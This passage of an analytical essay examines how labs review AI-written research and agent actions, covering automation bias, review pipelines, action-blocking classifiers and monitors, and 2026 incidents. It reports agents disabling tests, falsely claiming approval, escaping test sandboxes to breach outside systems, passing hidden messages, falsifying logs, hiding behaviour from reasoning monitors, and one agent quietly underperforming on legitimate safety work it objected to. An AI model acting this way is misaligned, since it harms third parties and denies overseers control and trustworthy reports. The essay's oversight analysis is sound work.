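The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from where they had started (the inexperienced group's were adjusted for differences between patients). Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so their figure is uncertain. For the experienced group, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues,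 2025), a much smaller study of six doctors, instead reports that learning with AI improved trainees' later work.

The fall in the Polish study may be due to reduced attention rather than lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over years. The doctors were using AI for other patients during those months and may have got out of the habit of searching hard when it was off. If so, they could reverse the fall quickly. Colonoscopy is also a visual task that changes little from year to year, whereas someone who reviews AI research has to keep learning new systems to stay at the same level.

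### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Adding a compulsory checkpoint does little by itself. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try a tool for reviewing scientific literature that stops at set points until a person confirms the result. After about 15 minutes, 35 percent rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. This was a survey of opinion after a short trial, so some of these people might have checked real work more carefully.

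An older idea is to make reviewers answer for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues (1996) had students and commercial pilots do simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But this finding comes from comparing people who reported feeling accountable with people who didn't, and careful people may be more inclined to feel that way. It does not show that managers can make reviewers feel accountable by telling them they are responsible.

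Money is an easy incentive to offer, but the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered had no measurable effect on accuracy. Only the top tenth of participants offered the bonus received it. It was £0.75 on top of £1.95, an average of about 7.5 pence per person. A larger or more attainable bonus might improve accuracy. Having to defend decisions to a colleague might too, and is closer to accountability, but it also takes up the colleague's time. Neither will help much at a lab that also judges its engineers by how much code they merge.

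Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer has better support. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people who formed their own view first relied on AI more appropriately and decided more accurately. But people dislike it. Islam and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance on AI but were rated worse than designs that took less effort. If a lab lets its engineers choose their own tools, they will probably choose the easier ones.

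With this method, an engineer reviewing the faster training code would write down how large a speed-up seems possible and what would count as a fair comparison before opening the agent's report. At five minutes per change, someone who reviews 20 changes a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes on this, so it makes sense only for the most important changes. The engineer must also be able to form a view unaided, and the AI group in the Trio experiment had less of that ability.

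The remaining option is to ask people less often, about more important things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Users clearly engage more with plans, but this doesn't show that they find more faults, because people also reject a plan when they have changed their minds or prefer another approach.

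The figures for permission prompts give a rough estimate of what a lab could gain by filtering out routine requests. Suppose the filter kept reviewers as alert as they are early in a session, so that they refused 17 percent of the dangerous commands they saw instead of the 5 percent they refuse late in a long session. The filter would then do more good than harm as long as it sent reviewers at least three in ten of the dangerous commands (5 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.29). Compared with the 13.6 percent average for all sessions, it would have to send them eight in ten. Either way, reviewers would still approve at least 83 percent of the dangerous commands they saw, so fewer requests would help only if reviewers also examined each one much more closely.

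Asking engineers for approval less often also weakens their skills, because engineers who see only the major decisions get less practice with the details behind them. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, but don't say how much practice would be enough. Half a day every two weeks would take 5 percent of an engineer's working time.

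## Using AI and mechanical checks as the reviewers

If people review fewer changes so that they can examine each one more carefully, something else has to judge the rest. A lab can use a pipeline that runs mechanical checks on each proposed change, passes it to an automated reviewer, and ranks what is left by risk. A person then reads the highest-risk changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage version in which people make the decisions at fixed points and otherwise supervise the agents that prepare and read the changes.

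### How a change moves through the pipeline

Mechanical checks come first in reviewing the agent's faster training code because they take little effort to run and apply the same rules every time. A type checker confirms that each function receives the kind of data it expects. A test might train a tiny model with the old code and again with the new, and fail if the results differ by more than a set amount. A test covers only the cases its author thought to include. If no test uses very long documents, the new code can mishandle them and still pass. Kamalı and colleagues describe a similar limit in the review tools of the 2000s and 2010s, which could flag a null pointer (a reference to data that isn't there) but could not suggest a simpler design or determine whether a change met its requirements.

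The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the checks. In some of the severe cases Zhang found in real coding sessions, agents merged changes without authorisation, falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, or disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. Ordinary permissions can prevent much of this. The agent that writes the code should not be able to edit the tests that check it, and the merging system should take the reviewer's verdict from the reviewer's own log. But new features need new tests, which someone other than the agent has to approve.

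The automated reviewer reads the change itself and can compare the code with its description. It can also rerun the experiment. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, AI systems try to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, they succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Rerunning the engineer's experiment would expose a result that the agent had invented, and several reruns would expose one it got by luck. But if the agent had tested the old and new code on different data, a rerun would repeat the unfair comparison.

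A reviewer model may also lack information that the engineer has. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk on OpenAI's review model, reports that access to the whole code repository improves the model's reviews considerably. The model still often has to guess what the developer intended, and it may not have access to the full environment where the code will run.

Reviewers use the ranking to decide where to look. It might be based on the files a change touches, how hard the change would be to undo, and any doubts the automated reviewer raised. It doesn't show whether the change is correct. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a tool of this kind for AI-written research. Pal and Mueller tried it on papers from FARS, an automated system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours.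 The tool maps the papers by novelty and by an automated reviewer's score, and shows which weaknesses recur, so that researchers can choose what to read.

About 76 percent of the 103 papers Pal and Mueller analysed scored between 5 and 6, which leaves little to rank by. They also warn that automated reviewers may reproduce errors like those in the work being reviewed. If that happens, a ranking based on the reviewers' scores would put a paper with a serious hidden flaw near the bottom, where nobody would read it.

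The engineer is left mostly with judgement calls, such as whether the comparison was fair and whether a faster run is worth a small loss. They also have to know what the earlier stages did not examine.

An invented example shows how the stages combine. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 faults. Mechanical checks stop 40, and the automated reviewer catches a third of the rest. A person then reviews the tenth of the changes ranked riskiest, which contains half of the remaining faults, and finds 30 percent of the faults in that group.

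| Stage | Faults arriving | Faults stopped | Faults merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | 100 | 40 | – |
| Automated reviewer | 60 | 20 | – |
| Ranking | 40 | – | 20 |
| Person | 20 | 6 | 14 |

In total, 34 faults get through. If the person read all the changes with the same care, 28 would get through, but the person would have ten times as much to read. Reading the riskiest tenth closely enough to find 60 percent of its faults would also bring the total down to 28. But if the ranking were no better than chance, the top tenth would contain only 4 of the 40 faults, and even close reading would find two or three. A lab can check the ranking by having people also read a random sample of low-ranked changes.

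### What automated reviewers catch at Anthropic and OpenAI

The figure of one-third for the automated reviewer in that example comes from Anthropic. The company looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users if it had reviewed every change.

These bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place, so catching a third of them is a real gain. If people had originally caught 30 percent of all such bugs, an automated reviewer that found a third of the remaining 70 percent would raise the total to about 53 percent. That assumes people go on reviewing as before and act on what the model finds. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching mistakes that some of the world's best engineers missed. But according to Osmani, people gave few of the company's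 changes a substantive review before it introduced the tool, so a careful human reader might have caught some of these bugs too.

The retrospective study started from known incidents, so it left out bugs that never caused one. A bug that takes a website down is noticed within minutes, but one that slightly biases an experiment may never be found. The result also may not apply to research code, since Claude.ai is a product. Engineers wrote the code that contained the bugs, so the one-third figure does not measure how well Claude finds bugs in code written by Claude.

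A catch rate also doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have to sort through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the reviewer flags 7 of those along with 5 percent of the 980 sound ones. Engineers then get 56 warnings, of which 49 are false. After a few weeks, they might start dismissing warnings without reading them and let through faults the model had correctly flagged.

OpenAI has faced this trade-off with a review model that, by November 2025, read every pull request in its internal repositories. Developers reacted positively to the model's comments more than 80 percent of the time. Trębacz explains that GPT-5 found many real faults but also raised many false alarms when prompted to report every possible issue. Prompting it to report only serious, high-confidence bugs reduced the false alarms but made it miss more real faults. Further training made the comments much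 more accurate than the basic model's.

She suggests judging each comment by its expected costs and benefits. In symbols, where p is the probability that the comment is right, a comment is worth making if

**p × harm avoided > cost of checking it + (1 − p) × cost of a wrong claim**

If checking a comment takes 15 minutes, a wrong comment does no other harm, and the fault would waste ten hours, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 2.5 percent chance of being right. If the fault would waste 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to one in 4,000. But developers who got 39 false comments for each correct one, the ratio at 2.5 percent, would stop reading them. A reviewer that developers like therefore has to withhold comments that are unlikely to be right, which is sensible for most code but risky for the code that trains the next model. Trębacz says the level of scrutiny should be adjustable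 for different parts of the code, so a lab could accept more false alarms where a mistake would do more damage.

Positive reactions measure whether developers found the comments useful, not how many faults the model missed. Developers can also be wrong about a comment. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought the model was wrong about her own old code and found only after an hour's work that it was right. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to assess the comments, but they found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain.

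The company also saw people starting to treat the model's approval as proof that code was safe to deploy. It tracks how many flagged issues remain unaddressed and did not consider this a prominent problem at the time. That count leaves out any faults that both the model and a developer who trusted it missed.

Automated help may also draw reviewers' attention to the easier problems. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance raised more minor issues but found no more of the serious ones. Models have improved quickly, so newer ones may do better. Still, a lab that counts comments or fixes could mistake a rise in minor findings for better protection.

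### Blocking an agent's actions before they happen

Claude Code's auto mode checks an agent's actions before they are carried out, because a reviewer that reads only finished code can't stop the agent from deleting a database while working. According to Anthropic, a classifier (here, an AI system that decides whether to allow an action) looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

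In the study where paid testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block, but some of those blocks were presumably justified.

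Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also excludes harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

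Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of them, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement did not come only from patching known examples. The attacks were synthetic, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

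Claude Code runs in auto mode by default for all internal use at Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

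Anthropic published measurements in September 2026, and it also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. This would add a useful check because most of the published evidence on auto mode comes from Anthropic, which sells it.

Blocking obviously dangerous commands protects a lab's systems more than its research. An agent that quietly drops some of the test questions its model fails has done nothing destructive or irreversible that would trigger the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

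### Replacing one of two radiologists

None of these studies randomly assigned real work to different mixes of human and automated review and then followed the outcomes. A large medical trial, MASAI, did this for breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI.

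In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores.

| | Two radiologists | AI and usually one radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
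| False positives | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. The extra cancers might all have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's preset standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse.

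This is good evidence that an automated reader can replace some human reading without letting more errors through. But AI research differs in important ways. Every mammogram is read to answer the same question, and follow-up eventually reveals most of the answers, so developers can train and test a program against known outcomes. A lab studying whether a new training method makes a model less honest has no comparable record. An AI model might also write code in a way that gets it past an automated reviewer, a problem that doesn't arise with tumours.

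The trial also kept a radiologist on every mammogram, so it supports replacing only the second reader, whereas the pipeline described above leaves most changes with no human reader. A missed fault in training code can also affect every later experiment that uses the model, while a missed cancer, however serious, harms one patient.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

A second reviewer is most useful if it notices what the first one overlooks. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure is higher. Where m is the share that each misses and r is the correlation between their misses, running from 0 for no association to 1 for identical misses,

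**share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5 percent.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only half as many of the errors the first one missed as an independent reviewer would. A much weaker reviewer that missed 60 percent of errors, but independently of the first, could do slightly better, leaving 18 percent undetected by both (0.3 × 0.6). So a lab choosing a second reviewer should look for one that makes different mistakes, even if it scores worse on its own.

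In Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 800 that people approved, and people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The totals imply that both let 110 through. If their mistakes had been independent, the number would have been about 100. The difference looks small because people missed so many commands, but it is clearer in their refusal rates. People refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5 percent of those it allowed. People therefore helped least where the classifier failed, perhaps because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

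#### Models that review their own family's work

Models from the same family share much of their training, so they are likely to share blind spots. OpenAI's coding system, Codex, includes both the model that writes code and the model that reviews it. Trębacz acknowledges the risk that the writer will avoid the reviewer's objections without being trained to. The writing model's code tends to look normal to a closely related model. OpenAI tests whether the reviewer remains effective in this arrangement.

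Using another developer's model as the reviewer should reduce the overlap in blind spots, but it may not remove it, since developers train their models on much of the same text and often with similar methods. It would also let a competitor's system read confidential research code. A lab could measure the overlap by planting faults and recording which ones each reviewer misses. The average overlap would understate the risk of sabotage, because a saboteur model that could predict its reviewer's blind spots would put the fault in one of them.

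#### Reviewers that trust their tools

Errors can also pass from one stage of a pipeline to the next. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether AI models that look for security flaws notice when a mechanical tool gives them false information. Eleven model set-ups from four companies did a total of 16,572 audits using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair consisting of a function with a known vulnerability and its repaired version. The researchers kept the code the same and changed the tool's notes. Some notes were true, some falsely reported that a missing safety check was present, and some falsely reported that an existing check was missing.

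Notes that wrongly said a check was missing did little harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. Notes that wrongly said the code was safe lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes on the same code. True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 points, which could have been chance.

In a pipeline, a report that all tests passed is an assurance of this kind. An automated reviewer that sees it may look less closely for the faults that the tests didn't cover. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who did the same. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction improved results on the original examples but failed on new ones. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it checked each of the tool's claims in a separate step and was then shown the ones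 it had refuted. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

Liu and Gao studied single functions, and a reviewer that could see the whole repository and run code might catch more false assurances. Other research they cite is mixed on how easily an attacker could exploit this weakness. In one study, misleading pull request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated review systems after the researchers refined the wording. In another, deceptive comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models.

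A lab can reduce the problem by giving the automated reviewer the code first, and the test results and the agent's summary afterwards. This takes little effort, and it resembles having people form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer.

#### Teams of agents

A lab might instead have agents discuss and criticise each other's work. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring problems or passing them on. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, but it did help to name one agent as safety lead or have a coordinator publish a safety specification.

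Two agents may both be able to recognise a fault and still let it through because each leaves it to the other. Appointing a safety lead would help with this problem but not with shared blind spots, and replacing one agent with a different model would help only with blind spots. A pipeline with several automated reviewers probably needs both different models and a named reviewer that must give a verdict on each kind of risk.

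### Where a machine can settle the question

Computer-checked mathematics avoids much of this. An AI system writes its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid. The checker is a fairly small program that applies fixed rules, so the proof's persuasiveness and the model that wrote it don't affect the result.

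People still have to check that the system proved the right statement. Suppose a lab wants a proof that every program meeting certain conditions is safe to run. If the conditions contradict each other, no program can meet them, so the statement is true but useless, and the checker would still accept the proof. A person has to read the definitions and the final statement and decide whether they match what the lab intended. This is far less reading than a long proof, but it can require deep knowledge of the subject.

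The review of OpenAI's proof on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, shows how computers and human experts can divide the work. On 26 October 2026 the company released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

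A proof checker could not have found that, because it can confirm that a step is valid but has no information about who first thought of it. It also cannot tell whether a formal definition captures what physicists mean by a quantum theory, or how much of a famous problem a theorem solves. The Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory also requires a proof of a "mass gap", a minimum energy for the theory's particles, and that part was still open in late November. Five experts could deal with such questions in weeks because the computer had already checked the steps. But few results get a committee of five experts, and a lab that produced hundreds of proofs a month would need to ration their time.

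Some AI research comes close to this. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a small training program, which is measured by timing the program. It reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People can accept such a result without following every change, provided that the correctness checks cover everything that matters. If they don't, a model can exploit the gaps to get a better score, which is called reward hacking.

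Ordinary experiments are only partly like this. Software can confirm that the training and test data don't overlap, that both versions used the same data, and that the numbers in the report match the logs. If a lab required these checks, people would no longer have to look for those faults by hand. A person would still have to judge whether a test of honesty measures honesty, or whether a method that works on a small model will work on a large one. Anthropic's agents ran into the second problem in their work on supervising stronger models, even though they had a clear score to aim for.

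Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI research a machine can check in this way. Anthropic could start by marking which of its 542 task types have a mechanical check that settles whether the work is right. Each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, so for mechanical checks alone to bring human reading back to the 2024 level, they would have to settle seven-eighths of it. The remaining eighth would contain most of the questions that need judgement, so each line would probably take longer to read than in 2024.

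## Finding failures after the work is done

Reviewers and automatic checks mostly try to catch faults before anyone merges the code or an agent acts. A lab can also check finished work by keeping records of what its agents did, having software or AI models search them for signs of trouble, and having people read what the search turns up. This can't prevent a failure the first time, but it can reveal it, so the lab can warn those affected and fix the cause. It can also cover work that people rarely read, such as the huge numbers of test runs used to measure what a new model can do. Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened in such tests.

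### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic measures Claude's hacking ability by having it attack simulated targets. The company told Claude that these simulations had no internet connection, but in some tests from an outside partner, a misconfiguration left Claude connected without either company knowing. The transcripts recorded everything Claude did, and Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

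According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began a search of its runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. By the next day it had gone through enough of the 141,006 runs to find three incidents in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

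The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. In September Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. This search left out a set of tests that also had internet access, including the one in which the fourth incident occurred. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation.

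Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

People could not have done this alone. If the average transcript has 2,500 words and people read 250 words a minute, one transcript takes ten minutes. Someone who does five hours of close reading a day, 220 days a year, could read 6,600 transcripts a year.

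| Set of transcripts | Number | One reader | 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 141,006 | 21 years | 9 weeks |
| Flagged in the wider search | 9.2 million | 1,400 years | 14 years |
| Whole wider search | 481 million | 73,000 years | 730 years |

The real times would probably be longer for security tests. The runs that led to the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which must have produced far more than 2,500 words.

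The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring because a search that caught only half of such incidents would have had a one-in-16 chance of finding all four. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, and the first scan looked only for signs of internet access. An agent that quietly biased an experiment would leave no such signs, so the result is not evidence about that kind of failure.

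An AI reviewer can also be misled by the transcript it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after it has acted. They missed the incident that worried the company most but caught the others. They missed it because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

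People had made much the same mistake. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the model. By September, it had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, varying the evidence they saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the most worrying model did until that evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

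So people decided to search, stopped the tests and worked out what the transcripts meant. Interpreting the transcripts took until September and overturned their first conclusion.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic had records that nobody had searched. At OpenAI, staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the serious harm occurred.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test gained access to some systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they had found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report, except for the date Hugging Face cut off the agents, which comes from Hugging Face.

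| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service; tests resumed on 7 July |
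| 11–13 July | Agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and made the connection |

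OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. By then, about eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw the behaviour that led to the intrusion. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that Hugging Face's disclosure said it did not know which model the attacker was using. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

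OpenAI's first problem was with the last term in the formula for whether review stops a failure, the chance that a finding is acted on in time. People had looked at the activity and noticed something was wrong, but they did not recognize how serious it was or tell everyone who needed to know.

Coverage was a problem too, because the monitors OpenAI used to read its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. The company says its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so the ones it had at the time might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and on 27 June on-call staff had decided not to.

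OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents can take many actions in that time. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of roughly 150 every half hour.

### Having AI reconstruct what happened

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the records. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company's offices, analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their investigation did not cover how OpenAI noticed and handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

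Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, all 1,300 would take one reader about 59 years. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Computing for the investigation cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. At the $2,000 a day assumed earlier for a reviewer, 50 hours of reading would cost $20,000.

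Using AI agents made the investigation faster but less reliable. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they could not have done the investigation in six days without AI. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

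To check whether they had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. Anthropic's first search had no comparable check, at least none that revealed the missing tests.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

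People can also miss failures because the software that should flag records for them is not running. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), based on the risk report that Anthropic published that August, describes one such case. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the replies, and a filter was supposed to check these conversations for dangerous biological content. From May 2025 to April 2026, a switch meant for internal testing turned off the filter's blocking, but it also turned off the flagging of conversations for people to read. About 50,000 people had 133 million conversations in that time.

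An empty list of flagged conversations looks the same whether nobody has misused the model or the filter is off. Anthropic also missed the fault when it formally assessed its own risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk when it published its first risk report in February 2026.

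Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could still search them. Claude Sonnet 5 scanned them, and people read 62 that it rated high-risk, excluding those by testers probing for weaknesses. None of the 62 gave real help to an attacker. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That seems plausible, but people read only about one conversation in two million, so the conclusion depends on how many dangerous ones the model missed.

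Reading a random sample would avoid that dependence but is a poor way to rule out rare events. When people read a number of randomly chosen conversations and find no misuse, they can be about 95 percent confident that

**true rate of misuse < 3 ÷ number read**

If people read 3,000 conversations and find none harmful, 133,000 of the 133 million could still be harmful. To show that fewer than 100 were, people would have to read about 4 million. A lab looking for rare failures therefore has to use software for most of the search, and it can make better use of people's time by having them measure what the software misses.

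Discovering that the filter was off would have been much easier. The commentary recommends regularly testing such filters with material they should catch, and keeping the logs independent of the switch that turns off blocking. If Anthropic had sent one test conversation through this filter every day and checked for the flag, it would have learned of the fault within a day.

### Records that agents write

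Searching past work is most useful when agents record what they are doing and why. In another case from the risk report, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents look for training data that monitors would judge harmless but that would make a model misbehave. This was legitimate safety research, but one agent objected that the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new methods and only refined old ones. It wrote this in the agents' shared notebook, and other agents followed its example. The automatic scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone who thought progress was slow opened the notebook and found the explanation.

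The scores showed no sign of this failure, and a person found it by reading a single file. But the failure was easy to understand only because the agents had written down their decision.

Training can make such records less informative. Suppose a lab penalises a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model may then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of to stop taking them. Anyone who searched the reasoning would find fewer mentions of shortcuts, even though the reasoning had become a worse guide to what the model did. This fault in the research process damages the evidence that people would use to find other faults.

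Anthropic has made a related mistake several times. In some of its training, the scoring system had access to the model's reasoning, which gives the model an incentive to write reasoning that scores well. Within the affected batches, the scorer had this access in up to 5.1 percent of cases for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2 and 2.7 percent for other models. Mythos Preview was better at concealing forbidden behaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. This may be because of the mistake, or simply because it is a more capable model.

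Agents can distort the record of their actions, though less easily than their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. These were small, obvious tests, apparently of ways to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. Whichever account is more accurate, a lab that relies on logged commands and outputs should store them where its agents can't change them.

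### How long failures go unnoticed

The delays in these cases ranged from three days for the shared notebook to about eleven months for the filter. Most of the delay came before anyone started looking. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting its search, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face a day after the alert of 19 July. Labs could therefore shorten the delay considerably by searching on a schedule instead of waiting for a reason to search.

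If a lab searches its records every T days, and each search has an independent chance d of finding a given failure,

**average delay = T × (1 ÷ d − ½)**

A weekly search that finds half of the remaining failures each time takes an average of 10.5 days to find a failure after it occurs, compared with 45 days for a perfect search every 90 days. The weekly search loses this advantage if it misses the same failures every time, as it would if the AI doing the search cannot recognise them. Repeating the search with different or newer models would help.

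Some damage is permanent even if the lab finds the cause. The risk report also describes how conversations from a study of deceptive behaviour got into Anthropic's training data. Filters meant to keep them out failed because people had copied the conversations before Anthropic added the markers one filter relied on, and staff had misconfigured other filters. The team found the problem only while investigating odd behaviour in a new model. By then, several generations of models had probably learned from the conversations, and deleting them from the dataset does not remove what those models learned.

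#### Coverage of work that nobody listed

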